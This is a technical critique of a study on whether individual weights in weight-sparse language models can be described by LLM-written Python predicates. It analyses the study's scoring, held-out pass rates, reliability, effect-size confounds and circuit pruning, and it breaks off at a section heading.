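A description can also score too high. Suppose removing a weight adds 6 nats to the loss where the predicate is true. Elsewhere, it adds 5 nats at 300 positions and subtracts 5 nats at 300 others. The changes elsewhere cancel, so recovery is 1 and the inverse is 0, even though the description omits the weight's substantial effects at 600 positions. A high score shows that the weight makes little net difference to the average loss at the other positions, but the weight may still affect predictions there.

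Using KL divergence for the score too would avoid both errors. One could calculate

KL recovery = 1 − KL_true / KL_all

where KL_all is the average divergence from the original model with the weight removed everywhere, and KL_true is the average with the weight present only where the predicate is true. KL divergence is never negative, so effects at different positions can't cancel. In the first example, the comma predicate would get 0.9. In the second, the 600 omitted positions would count against the predicate in full. The drawback is that this score treats helpful and harmful effects alike, so one would still need the loss to know whether the model benefits from the weight.

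Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use KL divergence in a closely related test. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simpler pieces that add up to the originals. A second network estimates, at every position, how far each piece can be removed without changing the output. This network serves as the predicate, although it is a trained network and not a function that a person can read.

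Braun and colleagues check these estimates by removing the supposedly unimportant pieces in many combinations, some random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible. Removing all of them at once is too weak a test, because two pieces can each matter while the effects of removing them cancel. A comment on Drori's post raises the same concern about circuits, where a researcher who removes many nodes at once can get almost any result by choosing nodes whose effects cancel.

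The same idea applies to a single weight. If a predicate is complete, removing the weight at any subset of the positions where the predicate is false should not change the predictions much. In the example with 600 omitted positions, removing the weight at just the 300 where it helps would add 5 nats, almost as much as removing it at the positions the predicate covers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test only one subset, the full set of positions where the predicate is false.

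Attention can carry a weight's effect to a later position, so the snippets can also be centred on the wrong token. If a weight acts at "from" but changes only the prediction at "import", the snippets will be centred on "import". The obvious predicate, which checks for "import", then has a recovery of 0, because restoring the weight there does nothing. The correct predicate checks for "from", and the language model could find it only from the fact that "from" tends to appear shortly before "import". The close agreement between recovery and one minus inverse doesn't rule this out, because effects can travel between positions and still add up. Comparing the measured recovery with the recovery calculated from the original ablation would show how often this problem occurs.

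### When the loss change is close to zero

Both recovery and inverse divide by ΔCE, so they become unstable when a weight helps and hurts by nearly equal amounts. In the first example, removing the weight added 6 nats where the predicate was true and took away 1 nat elsewhere. Here is what happens if the second number changes:

| Loss change elsewhere (nats) | ΔCE | Recovery | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
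| −1 | 0.0005 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| −5.9 | 0.00001 | 60 | −59 |
| −6.1 | −0.00001 | −60 | 61 |

Between the last two rows, the effect elsewhere changes by 0.2 nats and recovery drops from 60 to −60, even though the weight does almost exactly the same thing in both cases. A ΔCE of 0.00001 is ten times the noise floor, so rounding doesn't explain the drop.

In the last row, ΔCE is negative, meaning the model does better without the weight. A predicate then gets high recovery by picking out where the weight does harm, rather than where it helps, as it would for a helpful weight. Such a description may still be accurate.

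One remedy is to check whether ΔCE is clearly different from zero before dividing by it. Turner, Wu and Batson do something similar in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where they sort connections using a small range around zero that they treat as no effect. A connection counts as helpful if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average effect lies above this range, harmful if it lies below, and practically zero if it lies inside. Anything else is uncertain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could score only the helpful and harmful weights and report the others separately. Otherwise, a weight with a clear function but a ΔCE near zero can be grouped with one that does nothing.

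### Recovery relative to coverage

Since the chance score is about equal to coverage, dividing recovery by coverage shows how far a predicate exceeds chance. When effects stay at their own positions, this ratio also has a direct meaning. It is the average loss change at the predicate's positions divided by the average over the whole text. Here are some invented cases:

| Predicate | Coverage | Recovery | Recovery ÷ coverage |
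|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True at a random half of positions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Broad, just reaches the bar | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Narrow, just reaches the bar | 0.02 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| True at one position in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 500 |

The third and fourth predicates have the same recovery, but the fourth locates the weight's effect far more precisely. The last predicate has by far the highest ratio but misses 95% of the loss change, so the ratio can't replace recovery.

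The procedure already calculates coverage for every candidate, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report it for 20 weights that feed one neuron. Most of their predicates match a single token, so many are probably narrow. But a predicate that matches any lowercase fragment or any common punctuation mark could cover much of a text, and with a score of 0.8 it would count the same as one that matches the word "as". Reporting coverage for every weight that passes would show how many have such broad descriptions, and whether these are more common in the dense models than in the sparse ones.

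## How many weights pass the test on new text

Each description is the best of 100 attempts on one piece of text, so some score well on that text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore count how many weights still pass on text not used to write or choose the description. On their strictest measure, 15.0% of the sampled weights pass in the code model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m.

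### Twelve slices of text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sample nonzero weights uniformly across each model's MLP layers and test them on the text collection they chose for that model. Drori's models are tested on SimpleStories, which they were also trained on, so the "new" text may have been in their training data. It is new only in the sense that it wasn't used to write the descriptions of the weights.

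Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut each collection into twelve non-overlapping slices. On the first slice, they remove the weight, collect the snippets for Gemini and choose the best of its 100 predicates. They then score that predicate on the second slice for a single held-out result, and on each of the other ten for the robust rate. Because all twelve slices come from the same source, a predicate could pass and still fail on a different kind of text, a question they leave open.

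For the robust rate, each weight has ten scores, which they summarize by an average and a standard error (the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by √10). The average must be at least 0.75, and it must also be reliable, but they describe this second condition in two ways. In their methods section, they require confidence that the average clears the bar. In their results, the average must clear the bar and also lie more than two standard errors from a "not-interpretable" baseline. These invented weights show the difference, with the baseline set at 0:

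| Average score | Standard error | Average minus two standard errors | Confidently above 0.75? | Above 0.75 and confidently above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.05 | No | No |

Their plot of the averages matches the more lenient version in the last column. They don't give the baseline's value, but the second weight would pass even if the baseline were 0.5, the highest score they expect by chance.

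### The pass rates

The errors in this table are one standard error.

| Model | Text used to write the predicate | One new slice | Robust, ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao code model | 37.3 ± 3.9% | 35.3 ± 3.9% | 15.0 ± 1.7% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 ± 1.5% | 17.2 ± 1.4% | 9.6 ± 1.1% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 ± 1.4% | 9.0 ± 1.2% | 1.5 ± 0.6% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 ± 0.9% | 5.0 ± 0.6% | 0.4 ± 0.3% |

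Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list no sample sizes beside these rates, but one can estimate them. If a share p of n weights passes, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so n is about p(1 − p) divided by the squared error. For the code model, the first two columns both imply about 150 weights, and 56 and 53 out of 150 are exactly 37.3% and 35.3%. Here are the estimates for all four models:

| Model | Weights behind the first two rates | Weights behind the robust rate | Weights that pass robustly |
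|---|---|---|---|
| Gao code model | 150 | 440 | 66 |
| Drori, sparse | 730 | 720 | 69 |
| Drori, dense | 580 | 410 | 6 |
| Pythia-70m | 1,300 | 440 | 2 |

The last two robust sample sizes are especially uncertain because the errors are so small that rounding matters. Still, for every model except Drori's sparse one, the robust rate seems to come from a different number of weights than the other two rates, so part of the fall from one column to the next could come from a change in the sample.

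The difference between the sparse and dense models is far too large to be explained by which weights were sampled. For Drori's pair, the robust rates differ by 8.1 percentage points, about six and a half times the standard error of that difference. But these errors cover only the choice of weights within a model, not variation between training runs, and the study has only one pair of sparse and dense models meant to match.

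### Whether the gap widens

In their abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the gap between sparse and dense models widens once they discard unreliable descriptions. That is true of the ratio between the rates, but not of the difference. For Drori's pair:

| | Text used to write the predicate | One new slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse rate minus dense rate (points) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
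| Sparse rate divided by dense rate | 1.6 | 1.9 | 6.4 |

The difference between the two models hardly changes, because both lose almost the same number of percentage points at each step. The dense model starts with a lower percentage, so it loses nearly all of it. Between the code model and Pythia-70m, the difference even falls, from 30.3 points on one new slice to 14.6 on the robust measure, while the ratio rises from about 7 to almost 40.

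The ratio is probably the better measure of how much more often a sparse weight has a lasting description, but it is much less certain. About six of the dense model's sampled weights passed, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%, which would put the ratio between 4 and 30.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute the drop in how many dense-model weights pass on new text to the weights' initial scores. Fewer of the dense weights score near 1 and more score near 0.5, which a predicate true at half of all positions could reach by chance. Choosing the best of 100 predicates raises some of these weights' scores above the passing threshold, but on new text the scores drop below it.

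An invented pair of weights shows why ten slices remove more of these lucky passes than one does. Suppose one weight has a true score of 0.95 and another has a true score of 0.60, and both vary between slices with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the variation follows a normal distribution, their chances of clearing 0.75 are:

| True score | One slice | Average of ten slices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 84% | 99.9% |
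| 0.60 | 23% | 1% |

Almost a quarter of weights like the second one still pass the test on a single new slice of text. A model with many such weights would appear to have a modest number of interpretable weights, but most of these would fail if the test averaged over more text.

### How much of a score belongs to the weight

The ten slices also yield a measure that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call reliability. Scores differ from weight to weight partly because some weights really are easier to describe, and partly because each weight's score changes with the text. Reliability is the share of the variance that remains after subtracting the second part:

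reliability = (variance across weights − variance from the choice of text) / variance across weights

Reliability is the share of the variance in the weights' scores that does not come from the choice of text. If the variance is 0.10 and the choice of text accounts for 0.012 of it, the reliability is 88%. The sparse models have reliabilities of about 85–90%, and Pythia-70m has 47%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that a sparse weight's score is a fairly stable property of that weight, while much of what looks interpretable in Pythia depends on the slice of text.

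A related check compares each weight's score on the first slice with its score on new text. A line fitted to these pairs of scores would have a slope of 1 if the first score predicted the second perfectly, and 0 if it carried no information about the second. The four models rank in the same order by slope as by pass rate.

Reliability is hard to compare between models because it is a ratio, which can be low either because the text adds a lot of noise or because the weights' true scores don't differ much. If nearly every weight in Pythia has a true score close to 0, the real variance is small, and even modest noise makes up half of the total variance. Pythia's test text, The Pile, also mixes many kinds of writing, from code to legal documents, so two slices of it are likely to differ more than two slices of SimpleStories. That would lower Pythia's reliability even if its weights were no harder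 to describe. Longer slices would raise the reliability of every model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't say whether the percentages refer to a score from one slice or to an average over ten. If Pythia's 47% is the reliability of a single-slice score, a standard formula for averaging repeated measurements gives about 90% for averages of ten. If 47% is the figure for averages, the same formula implies that a single-slice score is only about 8% reliable in Pythia and about 40% reliable in the sparse models.

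This ambiguity affects how we interpret the drop in the code model's pass rate from 35.3% to 15.0% when scores are averaged over ten slices. A drop that large would be unexpected if sparse scores are very stable, but less surprising if single-slice scores are only 40% reliable. Extreme scores are another possible cause. If a weight's ΔCE is close to zero on one slice, its score there can be very negative. A weight that scores 0.9 on nine slices and −1.5 on the tenth averages 0.66 and fails, although it would pass the single-slice check on nine of the ten slices. Reporting the median of the ten scores as well would show how many weights fail for this reason.

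### Weights with large and small effects

The pass rate depends strongly on the size of a weight's effect, measured by the absolute value of ΔCE. In the sparse models, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the highest rates among weights with effects of at least 0.0001, about a quarter of which pass robustly. They also write that most of a sparse model's weights in the higher ranges are interpretable, which doesn't fit that number.

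About three quarters of the strongest weights fail the test, even in the sparse models. Rounding errors can't be the reason, because their effects are at least a hundred times the noise floor. Some of these weights may depend on distant context that the predicates don't test, and others may have several unrelated uses.

Because dense models have so few weights with large effects, effect size alone could produce a gap in the overall pass rates. Suppose 25% of strong weights and 5% of weak weights pass in every model. If 40% of a sparse model's weights are strong, its overall rate is 13%. If only 2% of a dense model's weights are strong, its overall rate is 5.4%. The sparse model looks more than twice as interpretable, even though weights with the same effect size are equally easy to describe in both models.

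Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the models rank in the same order within each range of effect sizes, which is evidence that effect size doesn't fully explain the ranking. That evidence is limited for the largest effects because the dense models have so few weights there, and nobody knows how a Pythia weight with a large effect would do on the test.

Sampling more of the strong weights would help. Turner, Wu and Batson ran into the same problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Among the connections from "IN" to the output tokens, the typical effect is 10,000 times smaller than the largest, with no clear break between connections that matter and those that don't. A uniform sample would consist almost entirely of weak connections, so to learn which connections help the model, they drew more from the top of the ranking. One could do the same with Pythia's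 weights, using an estimate that takes little compute to find the strong ones, and then compare them with sparse weights of the same strength.

Whether to correct for effect size depends on what one wants to know. Sparse training may make weights easier to describe because it concentrates each task in a few weights with large effects, in which case the correction would hide a real benefit. But if dense weights fail mainly because their effects are too small to measure on a sample of text, then their low pass rates are partly due to the test's limits, and the correction is needed.

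### The bar, the candidates and the language model

The threshold of 0.75 is a choice, and a lower one lets more weights pass, but the order of the four models was the same at every threshold Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried. They also varied the number of candidate predicates Gemini writes per weight from 1 to 150. With more candidates, the pass rate in the sparse models rises until it levels off at around 100, while the pass rate in the dense models stays low.

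Changing the language model makes much more difference. Repeating the procedure on the same weights with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave pass rates that differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with higher rates for stronger language models. Sparse models still had higher pass rates than dense ones with all four language models, including the original.

The 30-point spread is twice the code model's entire robust rate. At least some of this comparison used only five candidates per weight, so part of the spread might disappear with 100. Even so, a figure such as 15% depends on the language model and its instructions as well as on the weights. A better writer of predicates would probably find descriptions for more weights. The levelling off at 100 candidates suggests that Gemini was no longer producing better ones, but another model might.

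Rates from different studies aren't comparable unless the studies use the same language model. If someone ran the test on a new sparse transformer with a newer language model and found a rate of 25%, the improvement could come entirely from the newer language model. Rerunning the test on the old weights with that same language model would show whether it did.

### Different figures for the same work

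Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have published several ranges for the share of interpretable weights. An abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML has a more confident title, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, and higher rates than the robust ones in the July preprint:

| Where the figures appear | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| ICML abstract | 17–35% | 5–9% |
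| Preprint, abstract | 12–31% | – |
| Preprint, introduction (high-effect weights only) | up to 20–30% | 0–3% |
| Preprint, robust rates | 9.6–15.0% | 0.4–1.5% |

The ICML figures are the held-out rates from a single new slice, rounded to whole numbers. The range of 12–31% in the preprint's abstract doesn't match any column of its results. It may be left over from an earlier run, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't explain the mismatch. The robust rates are the ones to quote because they come from the most text and appear consistently in the preprint's results.

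No other group appears to have replicated the rates. Published criticism of weight-sparse models mostly concerns circuits for particular tasks, which involve a different procedure.

### Other differences between the models

The code model and Pythia-70m differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show much about sparsity alone. Python, for instance, has a small set of keywords and punctuation marks with fixed roles, which suits predicates that look up a single token. A dense model trained on the same Python might also have a higher pass rate than Pythia, but the study doesn't include one.

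Drori's pair is the better comparison, but even these two models may not predict equally well. The dense model probably has a lower loss, since sparsity usually raises it, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report only the sparse model's loss, which is 2.98. A model that predicts better may have learned subtler patterns, and weights that serve subtle patterns are harder to describe in a line or two of Python. Gao and colleagues chose sparse and dense models with similar losses to avoid this problem when they compared circuit sizes, but the study of single weights doesn't control for loss.

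The two models may not be the same size either. One of the sparse model's weights reads from residual channel 909, so that model must have at least 910 channels. The dense models Drori has shared include one with 512 channels and one that appears to have only 128. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show one weight from the dense model, and its indices, 126 and 75, would fit in a model with 128 channels or a larger one. If they used one of Drori's dense models, the architecture they call the same would have the same design but a different width. A narrower model has to pack its concepts into fewer channels, so its weights might be harder to describe for that reason alone.

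Testing more pairs would help, because a single pair can be misleading. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori compared circuits from sparse models of several widths with those from a dense model. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits at the same loss. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the advantage was smaller. If only one sparse model had been tested on that task, the result would have depended on which one it was. The models of different widths already exist, so running the weight test on several of them would mainly take computing time.

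### Counting the zeros

All the rates so far leave out weights that are exactly zero. In their conclusion, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zeros and write that "the great majority of parameters" in the sparse models have explanations. A zero weight needs no predicate, since it never has any effect.

At 99% zeros, a robust rate of 15% covers 0.15% of all the weights and leaves 0.85% unexplained. The same calculation for Drori's models, per million weights, gives:

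| | Gao code model | Drori, sparse | Drori, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 990,000 | 980,000 | almost none |
| Nonzero, with a robust description | 1,500 | 1,920 | 15,000 |
| Nonzero, without one | 8,500 | 18,080 | 985,000 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that attention weights pass as often as MLP weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show one attention weight with a clear pattern but don't report a rate for attention.

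With the zeros included, 99.15% of the code model's weights have an explanation, and 99 of those percentage points are zeros that result from the way Gao and colleagues trained it. A model with the same number of zeros would reach 99% even if none of its other weights could be described. By raw count, the dense model has the most weights with a robust description, eight to ten times as many per million as the sparse models, but it also has by far the most without one.

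If the weight from a channel to a neuron is zero, the channel has no direct effect on that neuron in any text, and someone reading the network can know this without running an experiment. In a dense model, almost every such connection could have an effect that someone would have to investigate. This is a good argument for giving the zeros some credit, but they are better thought of as weights that nobody has to explain. The weights in the third row of the table still need explaining, and there can be many of them. If OpenAI's released sparse model has about 4 million nonzero weights, then at the code model's robust rate 3.4 million of them would have no description.

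One could also count each weight in proportion to the effect of removing it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nonzero weights have an effect of 0.0005 and the other 900 have an effect of 0.000005. If 25 of the strong weights and 90 of the weak ones pass, the pass rate is 11.5%, but the passing weights account for about 24% of the summed effects. This measure would favour the sparse models, since their strong weights pass more often. It probably wouldn't rise much above a quarter, because that is roughly the pass rate among the strongest weights. Even a result of a quarter wouldn't mean that the descriptions explain a quarter of the model's performance, since the effects of removing weights one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together.

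## What the input weights of particular neurons do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined the input weights of four neurons one by one. Two of these neurons belong to the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing strings, so one can compare the descriptions of their weights with a separate account of what the neurons do.

### How the code model closes a string

For their string-closing task, Gao and colleagues used strings inside parentheses because their tokenizer always encodes `("` and `('` as single tokens. For example, the model might be given `print("hello` and have to predict the next token.

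Residual channel 207 carries a signal for a double quotation mark at the token `("`, and channel 205 carries one for a single quotation mark at `('`. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and neuron 2790 reads channel 205. Both neurons raise channel 985, so it is positive at either kind of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues call this channel a quote detector. The two neurons push channel 460, the quote-type classifier, in opposite directions, so it is positive at `("` and negative at `('`.

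An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 for its key and channel 460 for its value. Its query is almost the same at every position, so the head attends to the token with a large key, which is the one that opened the string. The head copies that token's value into channel 83 at the current position. A positive value makes `")` more likely and a negative one makes `')` more likely. To check that the query is nearly constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across the whole range of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

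The circuit's nine edges are:

| Connection | Edges |
|---|---|
| Channel 207 to neuron 863, and channel 205 to neuron 2790 | 2 |
| Each neuron to channels 985 and 460 | 4 |
| Channel 985 to the key | 1 |
| Channel 460 to the value | 1 |
| The head's value to channel 83 | 1 |

The circuit has 12 nodes because writing to a channel and reading from it count separately, so channels 985 and 460 appear twice.

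The weights from neuron 863 to channels 985 and 460 both act at double quotation marks, so the same predicate would probably fit both. But one helps the attention head find where the string opened, and the other supplies the kind of quotation mark to use.

### Weights into the two quotation-mark neurons

The two papers describe the same model, although Gao and colleagues' main text refers to 985 and 460 as neurons and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim name 863 and 2790 instead. Gao and colleagues' circuit diagram labels 863 and 2790 as neurons and 985 and 460 as residual channels, and it shows the same connections from channels 207 and 205 that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested.

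OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, gives the model's size as 118 million parameters, including zeros. The released model with 0.4 billion parameters discussed earlier, which Gao and colleagues used for counting brackets, is a different one. If the study's pass rates also come from the smaller model and 1% of its weights are nonzero, that model has about 1.2 million nonzero weights, still far more than the "tens of thousands" that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention. According to the guide, OpenAI trained the smaller model with a somewhat older method that handled several levels of sparsity at once, so some details of the training procedure described earlier may not apply to it.

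Here are the descriptions and scores for six of the weights into the two neurons:

| Weight | When it matters, according to the description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| W_in[207, 863] | Inside a double-quoted string in an assignment | 0.99 |
| W_in[864, 863] | After a colon, or at a double quotation mark, as in a dictionary | 1.00 |
| W_in[463, 863] | At a double quotation mark after a new line or colon, as in a docstring | 1.00 |
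| W_in[294, 863] | Inside a double-quoted span | 0.00 |
| W_in[205, 2790] | At a single quotation mark, or a parenthesis after one | 0.98 |
| W_in[316, 2790] | At a list item in single quotation marks | 0.34 |

Another weight into neuron 2790, from channel 180, scores 0.93. At least one of the two perfect scores is weak evidence for the description, because the weight's ΔCE is at the noise floor.

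Only the weights from channels 207 and 205 belong to the string-closing circuit. The other five are among the 32 edges that the circuit's explanation leaves out, so examining them individually adds information that the circuit study could not. Three of the five pass the test, though the one or two at the noise floor provide little evidence.

The description of W_in[207, 863] doesn't quite fit the circuit. The strings Gao and colleagues studied follow an opening parenthesis, but the description mentions assignments, such as `version="1.0"`. The predicate's code may cover more than its English label. Or strings in assignments may account for nearly all of the weight's effect on CodeParrot, even though the weight also matters after a parenthesis.

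W_in[294, 863] may have scored 0.00 because attention carries its effects forward to later tokens. If this weight acts at an opening quotation mark but changes predictions throughout the string, the snippets would be centred on the wrong tokens, as in the earlier example of "from" and "import". Checking where channel 294 is nonzero would test this. If it is nonzero at opening quotation marks and zero inside strings, the weight may have a simple description that the language model missed.

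The description of the weight from channel 316 fails in a different way. It seems to cover one of the places where the weight matters but omit most of the others, since only about a third of the weight's effect on the loss comes from list items in single quotation marks.

### Nine weights into a number neuron

Neuron 1863 in the code model activates mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that some of them matter at one-digit tokens, others at two-digit or three-digit tokens, and others at numbers in general or in other contexts. "Detects digits" is a fair label for the neuron, but it leaves out these differences between its weights.

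The division makes sense because a number such as 200 can be a single token with its own embedding, so nothing in the input marks "7" and "200" as the same kind of thing. The model has to learn from text that both are numbers, and this neuron seems to group them by reading different channels for numbers of different lengths.

If the descriptions are right, removing a weight for two-digit numbers should weaken the neuron's response to "42" and leave its response to "7" almost unchanged. The label for the whole neuron doesn't imply this difference. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report the neuron's activations after removing each weight, which would test the prediction directly.

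### Weights into a speech-verb neuron

The most detailed example is neuron 2461 in layer 1 of Drori's sparse model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim first looked at the neuron's input, the sum that goes into the GELU function. It averages −2.0 and reaches 3.5 to 3.9 at verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". Its lowest values, −7.2 to −6.4, occur mostly at "is" and "are". From these values alone, one would call the neuron a speech-verb detector.

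They then described the 20 input weights, out of 86, whose removal caused the largest KL divergence at any single position, and sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-verb activators | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered", "called", "wondered", "shouted" |
| Mental-verb suppressors | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood", "thanks" |
| Modal-verb suppressor | 1 | "would", "could" |
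| Punctuation gates | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| Specific-token gates | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The groups are partly a matter of judgment. "Wondered" could as easily be a mental verb, and "thanks" isn't a mental verb. Some of the weights also fail the test. The predicate for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, so it doesn't account for almost three quarters of that weight's effect on the loss.

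Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim defend the weaker descriptions as consistent with the roles of neighbouring weights in the same group. That defence can't support the modal-verb weight, which is the only member of its group, so one of the five roles rests on a single weight with a failed description. Even in the larger groups, resemblance is weak support. A language model given snippets from short stories will often mention punctuation, so a failed predicate about commas could be placed in the punctuation group whatever its weight does.

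A predicate alone also doesn't establish whether a weight is an "activator" or a "suppressor". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list the activators as positive weights and the mental-verb suppressors as negative ones, but a negative weight raises the neuron's input wherever its channel is also negative. Whether a weight is a suppressor at "thought" therefore depends on the sign of the channel at that word.

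They also suggest that the punctuation weights explain much of why the neuron is so low at "is" and "are", because these words tend to come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. But a weight contributes to the neuron only at positions where its channel is nonzero, so this explanation works only if attention has already carried information about the punctuation forward, so that the channel is nonzero at "is" and "are" too. Listing each weight's contribution at these words would show whether this happens.

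Even if it does, the effect on the model may be small. GELU turns an input of −2 into about −0.05 and an input of −7 into almost zero. So the drop from the neuron's average input to its lowest values changes the activation by only about 0.05, while the rise to its highest values changes it by almost 4. The low values at "is" and "are" stand out in a plot of the neuron's input, but they barely change what the neuron passes to the rest of the network.

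### What the weights add to a label for the whole neuron

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that a neuron's total hides contributions that cancel each other. These invented numbers for a neuron like 2461 show what they mean:

| Word | From speech-verb weights | From mental-verb weights | Everything else | Neuron's input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "said" | +5.5 | 0 | −2 | 3.5 | 3.50 |
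| "thought" | +4 | −5 | −2 | −3 | −0.004 |
| "garden" | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.05 |

The neuron is practically off at both "thought" and "garden", but only at "thought" do two large contributions cancel. Without the mental-verb weights, the neuron's input at "thought" would be 2 and its activation 1.95, so it would respond to "thought" as well as to "said". A label based on the neuron's activations wouldn't distinguish "thought" from "garden".

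Ablation is a good way to find negative weights that suppress a neuron. If removing a negative weight changes the predictions at "thought", the weight was probably making a neuron less active there. Activations from the intact model can't show this.

Multiplying each weight by its channel's value gives every number in the middle three columns, so predicates aren't needed to see that contributions cancel. The predicates are useful because they summarize where each weight matters over thousands of stories instead of at one word.

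Descriptions of individual weights also add less for some neurons than for others. The weights into the speech-verb neuron matter at clearly different words. But nearly all the descriptions of the weights into neuron 863 mention double quotation marks, so a label for the whole neuron would already cover most of what they have in common.

### Is it the weight or the channel?

These descriptions may work for a simpler reason. An input weight has no effect where its channel is zero, so a description of when the weight matters could mostly describe when the channel is active. For example, "matters at 'as'" might be a fact about channel 909 that has little to do with the weight from that channel to neuron 2461.

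The scoring method makes this a serious possibility. If a predicate were true exactly where the channel is nonzero, restoring the weight there would recover its entire effect. Restoring it everywhere else would recover nothing, because the weight would be multiplied by zero. Recovery would then be exactly 1 and the inverse exactly 0 for every weight that reads from that channel and has a measurable effect on the loss.

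Such a predicate would often satisfy the coverage cap too. AbsTopK usually keeps a quarter of the channels at each position, so the average channel is nonzero at a quarter of positions, half of what the cap allows. If a short function can identify those positions, all the measurable weights from the channel will pass, whatever the receiving neurons do. In Pythia-70m, channels are almost never exactly zero, so this shortcut isn't available.

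Gao and colleagues' findings about channels make the explanation more plausible. Randomly chosen nodes in their models, including residual channels, seemed somewhat interpretable, and making the weights sparser also concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer places. Gao and colleagues say they picked channel 83 as an example because it is especially clear. Across the training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere.

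Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare their descriptions of weights with a label for the neuron, but not with one for the channel. Their examples also can't show whether a description is specific to the weight or applies to its channel generally, because each weight into a given neuron comes from a different channel. In their account of the speech-verb neuron, they switch from weights to channels, writing of "channels whose predicates fire on speech verbs".

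Two weights from the same channel can still matter in different places, because the rest of the neuron's input affects what each one does. Suppose a channel holds +3 at digits and −3 at commas. It feeds two neurons, one through a weight of +1 and the other through a weight of −1, and each neuron's other inputs add up to −1. Removing the weight changes the neuron's activation by these amounts:

| Weight | Change at digits | Change at commas |
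|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.11 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 2.11 |

A good description of the first weight would mention digits, and a good description of the second would mention commas. A description of the channel would have to mention both, and readers couldn't tell from it which matters for which neuron. If this were common, describing the weights separately would be worth the effort.

To test whether a weight's description is specific to that weight, one could sample a set of channels and several weights from each, all leading to different neurons. The language model would write a predicate for each channel from the places where the channel's value is largest, without seeing any ablation results. The usual restoration test on new text would then compare this predicate with each weight's own. If the channel's predicate scored about as well, the weight's description would mostly repeat the channel's.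 If it scored much worse, the weight's description would contain something specific to the weight. Testing a predicate based on the neuron's activations in the same way would show how much of the description comes from the neuron.

A version that takes less work would test the existing predicates on other weights. If a predicate still works for another weight from the same channel but fails for another weight into the same neuron, it probably describes the channel. The study's uniform samples may contain few pairs of weights that share a channel, so this version would also need new weights chosen for the purpose.

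If the channels explained most of the scores, interpreting a sparse model would take far fewer descriptions. In a layer with 3,000 neurons and 1% of its input weights nonzero, each channel feeds 30 neurons on average. One description of the channel could replace 30 descriptions of weights, and the weights would show which neurons receive the signal and with what sign.

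## Whether removing parts shows how the model works

All these descriptions, whether of weights or channels, depend on ablation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one weight and leave the rest of the model unchanged, while Gao and colleagues look for a circuit by removing almost everything else. Drori has shown that this second approach can produce small, readable circuits that the full model doesn't use. Some of that criticism also applies to removing single weights.

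### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues call their search pruning. It gives every node in the model an on/off switch m. If the switch is on, the node keeps its normal value x. If it is off, the node stays fixed at x̄, its average over the training text:

value used = m · x + (1 − m) · x̄, with m either 1 or 0

A node's switch has the same setting at every token of every prompt. The pruning program looks for the settings that minimize

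task loss + λ · (number of nodes switched on)

where λ is the price of one more node. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch with only two positions, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The program therefore stores a number between −1 and 1 for each node and turns the node on when the number is positive. When it computes gradients, it replaces the sharp step with the slope of a smooth curve.

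After this search, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15 on each of the 20 tasks, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct completion. The program also fits a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores because pruned models are often badly calibrated, though Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is justified. They run the search 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good search settings.

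This search produced the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models. Gao and colleagues also delete a circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. This severely harms performance on the task, so the task must depend on those nodes. But the nodes may do something different in the full model than in the circuit, where nearly all other nodes are fixed at their average values.

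### A circuit that predicts the full model's mistakes

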